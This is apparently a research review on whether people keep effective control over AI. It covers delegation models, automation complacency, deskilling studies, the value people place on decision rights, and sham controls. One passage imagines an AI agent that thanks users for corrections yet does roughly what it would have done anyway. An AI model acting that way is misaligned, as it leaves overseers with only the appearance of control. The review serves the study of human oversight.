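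The models also treat the two parties' efforts as substitutes, so that one party's knowledge makes the other's redundant. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, show that some of Aghion and Tirole's conclusions can reverse when the efforts complement each other. Their example is Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for fifty versions of a cardboard box. The designers often described his constant interventions as motivating. A person who uses an AI's drafts to find out what she wants may likewise have more reason to get involved as the drafts improve.

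A more serious limitation is that the principal knows α. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models people who misjudge how capable their AI is. Those who overrate it cut their own effort too much, and over some range a larger AI then makes the combined performance worse. For those who underrate it, performance still improves as the AI gets larger, but more slowly.

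Experience does not reliably correct such misjudgements. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan study a decision maker who must act, for example by ordering a biopsy, to find out whether the machine was right. She may keep doubting and overruling the machine forever, or wrongly conclude that it is better than she is. Admissions officers have the same problem because they see how admitted students perform but not how rejected applicants would have done.

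Aghion and Tirole also assume that α stays the same whatever the principal does. Catalini and colleagues argue that alignment needs continual maintenance, and that if oversight stays fixed, it decays once AI systems' abilities exceed people's capacity to verify their work. If they are right, the person in the first example could not count on α staying at 0.95 after cutting her effort to 0.06, because her checking helped keep it there.

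Finally, each model covers a single decision. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the approach to a series of decisions, in which an organisation adjusts the AI's authority as it learns how well the AI performs. But people also change over a series of decisions. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find that when skill depends on past effort, more AI assistance can lower productivity. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an overseer who has lost practice has a higher *k*. If years of approving proposals had doubled *k*, she would choose an effort of only 0.25 even after noticing that α had fallen to 0.5, half the effort she would have chosen before.

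## Do people stay attentive, motivated and skilled when an AI does most of the work?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people check a reliable AI less because checking gains them little. Psychologists describe the same behaviour as automation complacency, in which people who supervise a dependable machine watch it less and less closely. The two explanations differ on whether people will resume checking when it becomes worthwhile. Someone who stopped because checking wasn't worth her time will start again, but someone whose attention has drifted may not notice that anything has changed.

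After an AI has done most of the work for a while, a person may also put in less effort even when she has to manage without it, and after some months she may no longer be able to do the job. The evidence is fairly strong on attention, more limited on motivation and mixed on skill.

### Attention while the AI is working

In an early field experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them a better AI than others. The recruiters had to judge each candidate's maths ability (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare each judgement with a real score.

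The recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. Big Think reports that they spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI stayed more critical and got better at using it. This fits the prediction from Athey and colleagues' model that an organisation can sometimes do better with a worse AI. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins, describes the recruiters with good AI as having become "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". The claim that they became less skilled goes too far, because a batch of 44 résumés can show that people learned less than others, but hardly that they lost skills they already had.

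In a more recent study of chatbot use, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a particular task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

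In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, people solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

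The 80% figure overstates the harm because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is a better guide. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was faulty. If it had no effect on the other puzzles, then about 27% of the time, consulting it led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved, which is still a lot for a tool they were free to ignore.

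Not everyone relied on the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it once or never, and their accuracy didn't depend on whether it would have been right. They trusted AI less than the others did and scored higher on a scale of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, but they did no better on a short intelligence test. So they differed from the others more in motivation than in ability. In the first experiment, though, people with higher test scores were less likely to follow wrong advice.

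The second experiment also gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This had no clear effect on how readily they accepted the chatbot's answers unchecked, although in Aghion and Tirole's model urgency makes people approve more proposals that way. Participants under time pressure consulted the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for the rest, and followed its wrong advice about as often (72% against 75%). Perhaps the rate of following wrong advice was already too high to rise much.

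The third experiment is the best evidence that people can recover their attention. For each correct answer, some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. They also learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

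Yet the rewards and feedback helped people even more when they had no chatbot. On the one puzzle each participant solved alone, accuracy was 64% with rewards and feedback and 42% without. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, it was 46% and 31%. On average, the motivated participants scored about 19 points lower with a faulty chatbot than alone, and the others scored about 12 points lower. The motivated participants were better overseers, but they were still much worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes than at avoiding the same mistakes by themselves.

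Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Pay raises what a good decision is worth to the person, which is *B* in Aghion and Tirole's model. Feedback helps her judge how far she can trust the AI, which is α. The difference matters to an employer who can afford only one. In many jobs, including admissions, such quick feedback does not exist.

### Approving less and interrupting more

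Laboratory participants have little stake in the puzzles and don't choose the chatbot, unlike developers who use AI agents on their own projects. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

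Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently, by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which is standby control. If so, the fall in approvals does not necessarily mean that users have lost effective control. The approvals may also have added little control to begin with. Developers approve more than nine in ten of Claude Code's individual requests, so many of them were probably approving out of habit.

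The figures don't quite establish this. A new user who reviews each step before it runs can reject a bad one, and so has less need to interrupt. Those rejections aren't counted as interruptions, so some of the rise in the interruption rate may only replace them. Anthropic also plots automatic approval and interruption separately, and the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. Both averages could then rise even if the automatic approvers had stopped watching. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more correction whoever supervises them.

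Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the person corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the person had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

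Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a session with the agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff could still have been stepping in whenever they needed to, only less often because the agent had improved, or they could have stopped checking its work. Telling these apart would require measuring how many of the agent's mistakes staff missed, for example by deliberately planting mistakes and counting how many they caught.

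The agent now starts some of the oversight. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can alert a contented overseer who relies on warnings, provided the agent is unsure at the right moments. They don't help when it is confident and wrong, which is the situation Shaw and Nave created.

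Software is also a favourable case, because developers can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Among customers who build their own products on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude estimated them and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

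A fall in approvals is weak evidence that people have lost control of an agent. Many experienced users are still willing to intervene, and some intervene more often than they used to. But nobody knows what share of an agent's serious mistakes they catch.

### Effort after the AI has gone

An overseer who relaxes while a good AI is working may have lost nothing, as long as she can still make an effort when she needs to. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that had already been given the answers. They could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone.

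Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Because there was no penalty for a wrong guess, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this test with the chatbot's help, so the AI group may have ended up with less able people. The second experiment therefore began with a short pretest without AI. The third also had a pretest, and used reading comprehension instead of fractions. The table gives the results for the last three problems, which both groups did alone.

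| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the chatbot solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence on whether they gave up more often is weaker. In the second experiment, which was the largest and corrected the flaw in the first, the difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

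Liu and colleagues suggest that users differed in ways this average doesn't show. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start, and a pretest of three easy problems would not reveal that.

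Skipping is also an imperfect measure of motivation. By the end, the people without AI had practised on a dozen problems, while some of those with AI had practised on hardly any. The last three problems were probably harder for those who had practised little, and people give up sooner on things they find hard. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, low effort alone does not show that someone cares less. Skipping would also account for only about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

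Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the loss of persistence, neither of which they tested. One is that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. Each answer from the AI would then make working alone less attractive the next time. The other is that people who seldom work alone never find out what they can do. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect could fade within hours or build up over years of use.

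Research on education often finds that AI tools make students more motivated. The 2026 meta-analysis *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites several studies with this result. In one, Iranian students of English whose lessons included ChatGPT surpassed a comparison group in motivation and writing accuracy. In another, Chinese university students became more motivated over eight weeks with Duolingo and similar tools, which made them less anxious and gave them a greater sense of control.

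These studies lasted for weeks, which is a strength, but they concern people's motivation on a course that includes the tool. Liu and colleagues looked at what people do when they lose it. A student could enjoy learning with ChatGPT and still give up quickly without it.

A person's role in the work may matter more than whether they use AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that writers who play only a passive role in the early, creative stage can be less satisfied and produce worse work. The effect may be stronger for writers who were better to begin with. By analogy, an admissions officer who decides what kind of class the university needs and lets the AI sort the applicants may stay more interested than one who only approves the AI's list.

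People sometimes make less effort even though what they want hasn't changed. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, by Chen, Gong and colleagues, describes an experiment in which AI helped professional illustrators reach a decent picture quickly, but further effort then improved it much less than it otherwise would have. An illustrator who stops at that point may care about good pictures as much as ever, but she has less reason to keep going, and the result can be worse than if she had worked without AI.

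### Skill over months

The best evidence on whether people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

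A fall of six percentage points means that some patients went home with growths that their doctors would previously have found. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame, according to Fortune (2025). But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

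A later trial in Norway found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres, which is slightly different from the Polish study's measure. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

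| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The apparent lasting improvement in their final figure disappears after adjustment for differences between the patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn something from the AI that they would retain without it, but found neither learning nor deskilling.

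The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study, because both are compatible with a moderate decline in the odds of finding a growth. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in those odds, and the corresponding range in the Polish study is a fall of 11% to 47%. The Norwegian figures for less experienced doctors are also uncertain, because three of the seven carried out 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

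The two studies may have measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI at a time when their centres were using it routinely, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who have the tool on most days may half expect it to be there, while those who know it has gone have a reason to look harder. If this explains the difference in results, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled, and could recover much faster.

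People who learn a job with AI may not acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use a chatbot that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%). They weren't significantly faster either, because some spent many minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

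The gap was widest on debugging, or working out why code fails. This is bad for oversight because debugging is much of the work of checking an AI's code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Four others who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people who let the chatbot write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the best scores may partly reflect greater curiosity.

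People were strongly tempted to delegate. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the second pilot, after clearer warnings.

The main experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, so it cannot show what happens over a career. Studies of longer periods point in the same direction. Liu and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues, who found that secondary-school students did worse in maths on their own after practising with GPT-4, and that a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. Shen and Tamkin cite Wu and colleagues, who studied everyday writing such as performance reviews and welcome emails. People wrote better with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task they did alone, which is a failure to gain skill rather than a loss of it.

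### Does less effort mean less wish to steer?

Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over society little by little as AI takes over what they used to do. The evidence is very indirect. A participant who skips a fraction problem without losing pay is unlikely to miss it, and she might still refuse to let an AI decide where she lives or how her country is governed.

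The larger claim would hold only if the loss of effort lasted beyond the session, spread to quite different activities, and affected which goals people choose as well as how hard they work toward them. Liu and colleagues' participants faced the same kind of problem before and after they lost the chatbot, and someone else set the goal both times.

People may also save effort on one task to use it on another. If the admissions officer stops reading routine files and interviews borderline candidates instead, her measured effort per file will fall sharply, yet she may have more influence on the final class than before. None of these experiments tracked what people did with the time they saved.

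Some results suggest that people still want to judge for themselves. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, small rewards and immediate feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. Such small changes probably wouldn't have had this effect if participants had lost the disposition to think for themselves. Some Claude Code users also stop the agent to change their request, which is a way of setting goals.

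The results on confidence are more troubling for control. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Someone in this position may want very much to get things right and still not intervene, because nothing seems to need correcting. Standby control depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and the chatbot's fluent explanations may have kept them from noticing. A society could lose control in this way without becoming apathetic, if its citizens would object to a bad decision but rarely suspected that a decision was bad.

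## Do people want to decide, or only to feel in charge?

People who put little effort into checking an AI may still want the decision to be theirs. Economists test for this wish by offering people money to give up a decision. Psychologists have studied a weaker wish, to feel in charge, which even a button that does nothing might satisfy. If people mainly want to feel in charge, they could be content with formal control and not miss effective control when they lose it.

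### What people pay to keep a decision

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game for students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite and paid her 40, one was the agent's favourite and paid him 40, and the rest paid nothing. Each player chose how much to spend on a chance to learn where all the cards were. The player without authority then recommended a card, and the player with authority picked one.

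Before all this, the principal could transfer her authority to the agent for the round, but she could not take it back. The transfer made the agent search harder, because he could take his favourite card whenever he found it. If that card also paid the principal well, she lost little by letting him choose. A principal who cared only about points should therefore have given up authority when the agent's favourite paid her 35 and kept it when it paid her 20.

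| Agent's favourite pays principal | Principal's favourite pays agent | Predicted transfers | Actual transfers | Principal's average earnings if she kept authority | If she gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Most principals kept authority even when it cost them a good deal. Comparing the earnings of principals who delegated with those who didn't can't prove this, because principals chose whether to delegate, and those who did may have been better players. So Fehr and colleagues also asked each principal how hard she expected the agent to search, and used her answer to calculate what she would have earned by delegating. In the two versions of the experiment where delegating paid more, 68% and 92% of the decisions to keep authority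 were mistakes by the principal's own estimate. Practice helped only a little. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people hate being overruled. After a transfer, the agent's favourite card paid the principal the same whether or not she had found her own. But if she had found her own and the agent ignored her, she was less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues suggest that she regretted the transfer because she could see what she would otherwise have won. A principal can avoid this regret by keeping authority or by not looking for her card. Principals who had given up authority most often made no effort at all.

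A principal might also keep authority because she dislikes gambling on a stranger, in which case she would still care about the result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to rule this out. Their principal chose a project and an effort level, which set the project's percentage chance of success. She also stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide instead. At exactly that level, she should find deciding and delegating equally attractive, and each amounts to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later she put a cash value on the same two gambles, with no mention of agents or decisions.

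A principal who cares only about results should value the two gambles equally, however cautious she is. On average, principals valued the delegation gamble 16.7% more. Suppose a principal values the gamble she gets by deciding at 100 points and the gamble she gets by delegating at 117. She treated them as equal during the game, so making the decision herself must have been worth about 17 points to her.

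In all ten versions of the game, most participants placed a positive value on deciding. They valued it more when the stakes were higher, so they were not just placing a small fixed value on the fun of choosing. They also valued it more when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. This is encouraging for human control, because in Aghion and Tirole's model closer alignment only gives people less reason to investigate.

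Why people like deciding is less certain. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that compared the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance, and found that only self-reliance mattered significantly. By contrast, Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who thought that slave owners would never vote to end slavery because of their "love of domination". An obedient AI could satisfy a love of domination quite well, but it would do less for someone who wants to rely on herself.

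In *Delegation and Motivation*, Angst and Borowiecki (2011) ran a similar experiment with 130 people and found that agents considered it a burden to receive the right to decide. The results may differ from those of the other experiments because the principals there started with the right, and people often value what they already have more than what they might acquire. If so, people will resist giving up the decisions they make now, but a generation that grew up with AI making those decisions might not ask to make them.

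### Paying for a manual mode

The agents in these experiments were people, but Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) asked about machines in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. In their first study, people preferred an AI system with a manual mode, which returns control to the user, even though the AI was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra. According to Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), the study offered 97 Americans a choice between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. Most wanted the override even though they knew that self-driving cars had a better safety record than human drivers, arrived sooner and suffered less wear.

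Arnestad and colleagues call this a "thirst for illusory control", which overstates the result. A car that drives better than people on average could still get stuck on a farm track, and an owner might sensibly pay for a way to get it out. The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody paid the 10%.

The other studies concern blame. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly injured two drivers. Half also read that the car had a manual mode the owner had chosen not to use. This half blamed the owner more than the other half did, and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. Dinerstein reports the same pattern for a surgical robot that cut an artery, an AI that missed a tumour on an X-ray and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings.

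People assigned this extra blame even when the human had no time or ability to take over, which is hard to defend on any account of control. On the conditional account, the owner had power only if she would have succeeded if she had tried, and with a fraction of a second to react she would have failed. People seem to have treated formal control as if it were effective control. They may have done so because the manual mode made it easier to imagine the human preventing the accident. In a further study, participants found this easier to imagine when a manual mode existed, and they also saw the human as more of a cause of the accident.

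A manufacturer therefore gains from a manual mode that nobody can use in time, because customers will pay for it and will take more of the blame when the car crashes. Neither benefit gives the manufacturer a reason to make the manual mode work.

### When overseers notice that they have no choice

Overseers judge their own position somewhat better than onlookers do. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so different participants had six, four, two or only one available. In the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one bad outcome to judge.

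Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others. They also saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had known less about the situation. They could refuse the single action, but refusing would not save the drone. Across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. The single-action group also performed better, because the AI's choice was correct in the first nine flights and they could select nothing else.

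It is unclear whether these participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no difference between groups in how responsible people thought the AI was, but the detailed results show a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

People who could choose from two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that a designer could get the same effect with a pseudo-choice. Cutting six options to two gives the AI a lot of influence over the decision, but it barely changed how responsible participants felt. If the AI had wrongly greyed out the one safe action, a person choosing between the other two could have felt fully responsible for a crash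 she could not have prevented.

The study is limited because it used novices and a simulated drone, and collected responsibility ratings only at the end. Still, it suggests that people notice having no choice more readily than they notice their choices narrowing.

### Controls that do nothing

A more direct test is to give people a control that doesn't work and see whether they mind. Vaccaro and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), which is unrelated to Dinerstein's article of the same title. Their participants browsed a social media feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. For some, the slider only shuffled the posts at random. Participants were more satisfied with feeds that had sliders, "whether they worked or not". When the feed did not match what they had asked for, participants often blamed themselves.

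Such controls are called placebos, after the sugar pills that make some patients feel better. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) gives the everyday examples of buttons at some pedestrian crossings and close-door buttons in some lifts.

The original effect was large, about one point on a seven-point satisfaction scale, but later experiments found only a small one. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the experiment with 762 people drawn at random from the American population. They estimated that providing a setting raised satisfaction by only 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that the true figure was below 0.45. They suspected that their sample or design had weakened the effect, so they tried again with 123 regular Twitter users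 and a procedure closer to the original, but the effect was still small.

Hsu and colleagues also tested why a placebo might work. They found little support for the idea that people value having a control even if they never touch it, as the buyers of manual overrides seemed to. People who had a slider but ignored it felt no more in control than people without one. The small effect came from using the slider, probably because users expected it to improve the feed and then saw what they expected. But only 28% of those with the fake slider tried it, and using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

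So people can feel in charge without having effective control, but sham controls are not a very powerful way to produce that feeling. Participants in this experiment spent one minute with a feed in which little was at stake. An AI agent that asks for approval at every step, thanks its user for each correction and then does roughly what it would have done anyway might be much more convincing. Unlike a slider, a chatbot can also explain how it has followed an instruction.

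### What people say they want from AI

People who use AI do say they want to stay in control of it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) offered people in a negotiation an AI that advised them, one that coached them or one that acted for them. The great majority of those who preferred the adviser said they wanted to keep "full control", and they accepted more mental work in return. Those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. The paper calls this extra work a "control premium". It resembles what Bartling and colleagues measured in cash, but here the evidence for the motive is what people wrote afterwards.

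In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. Those who felt able to shape a chatbot's output felt more in control of the experience and also reported that AI had made them capable of more. This may mean that control helps people get more out of AI, or that people who are good at using AI feel in control of it. Adenuga and Dodge point out that self-reports measure only perceived agency, so a chatbot that made its users feel influential without giving them more control could get the same answers.

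The wording of such questions matters. Hsu and colleagues measured control by asking people how far they agreed with "I felt in control" and how far they disagreed with "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control". The correlation between answers to these similar-sounding statements was only 0.36, compared with 0.66 for two questions about satisfaction. Many people evidently felt in control but also attributed the feed to outside forces, or did neither. The second statement is closer to measuring effective control, so a survey that uses only the first could miss a loss of effective control.

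Wanting to do something oneself is also different from wanting to make the decisions about it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, finds that people consider the value of taking part in an activity as well as the benefits and risks of automating it. It suggests that AI should take over the tedious parts and leave people the parts they enjoy. But someone might love cooking and not care who chooses the menu, while the admissions officer might be glad to stop reading files but insist on deciding what kind of class the university admits. So an AI that left people all the enjoyable work could still make most of the decisions that matter.

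These answers are all about people's own tasks, so they are poor evidence of whether the public would trust AI with public decisions or reject handover. A person who lets an AI book her holidays may not want one to set her taxes. A poll on handover would also need to specify whether people could take the authority back. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm more when they had some control over the final decision. If voters are similar, a question that mentions a public veto will attract more support for AI government than one that doesn't, but we won't be able to tell from the answers whether anyone expects the veto to be used.

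### Holding on to the right and losing the power

The laboratory evidence counts against one version of the fear that people will give control away. Most of Fehr and colleagues' principals refused an open and irreversible transfer of authority, even when it would have paid them well. People may similarly resist proposals to hand decisions to AI outright, even if the AI is well aligned.

But drift can happen without such a transfer. The principals who kept authority and then failed to find the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94.1% of the time. This was sensible, because an agent who had found the cards usually recommended his own favourite, which paid the principal more than the face-up card, and an agent who had not found them nearly always recommended the face-up card. Still, these principals were rubber-stamping recommendations just after they had chosen, many of them at a cost,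 to keep the right to decide.

Holding authority did make people work harder. In one version, principals with authority paid for a chance of finding the cards about ten percentage points higher than the theory predicted, and across the experiment the excess did not fade with practice. This is good evidence that a right to decide can itself create motivation to steer, but it is doubtful that this would be enough with a very capable AI. In the version where each player's favourite card paid the other player 35, a principal facing an agent that found the cards 99% of the time would do best to pay for only about a 10% chance of finding them herself. Adding another ten points would double her effort, and she would still fail to find the cards in four rounds out of five.

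Removing the right to decide seems to do more damage. Between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort, although a small effort cost them little and would nearly always have increased their earnings. If a government gave an AI the final say and kept officials as advisers, many of them might stop forming their own views, which would make it harder to take the decisions back later. This is a reason to keep the formal right even when it has little immediate effect.

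Someone who wants to rely on herself should object if she discovers that her veto makes no difference, but she may not discover it. In the drone study, only the people with a single button felt clearly less responsible, and an AI can gain most of the influence over a decision while its overseer still has two buttons.

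## Is a willing overseer enough when the AI knows more?

People who overestimate their influence over an AI can sometimes correct the mistake by checking how much they have. Suppose the admissions officer has already done so. She cares about the result, has time to read, and works for a university that honours her decisions. But the AI now drafts the whole admissions policy, using patterns she cannot follow in the careers of past students. If motivation is enough to sustain control over time, she should still find some way to stay in charge.

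### Seeing a mistake coming

To stop a mistake before it does harm, an overseer has to predict it. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested how well people do this with a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags on the moon. In Zurich, 119 students first played 30 rounds themselves, then watched the first half to three-quarters of 40 recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human, and guessed whether each would succeed. They had a reason to try, because two of their guesses were drawn at random and they earned eight Swiss francs for each one that was correct.

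Participants guessed right for about 58% of the AI's landings and 67% of the human's. The two pilots succeeded equally often in the recordings, so the gap did not come from a difference in ability. The AI flew in an unfamiliar way. It tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground to the middle, while people usually steadied the craft above the target first. Knowing which pilot they were watching made no difference to participants.

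The students also didn't notice the gap. When asked afterwards how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Students who were better at landing the craft themselves wrongly thought they had predicted better too. This counts against the hope that practice at a job will keep people good at overseeing it, though these students were not experts, and only about one in ten of their own landings succeeded.

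Someone who guessed "success" every time would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students who watched the AI fly. The students could not have known this, because they received no feedback on their guesses. But the comparison supports a point Kandul and colleagues make in passing, that a person can predict a system from its past accuracy without understanding how it works.

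The AI in this experiment was a small neural network that did one thing, and the students had little time to get used to it. People can do better with more complicated systems. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that people can predict a complex algorithm if it is "available, compact, and aligned", which means roughly that it applies a single idea people already have in the way they would. An AI that ranks applicants by how clearly they write might qualify, but one that has found its own signs of promise in thousands of career histories probably would not.

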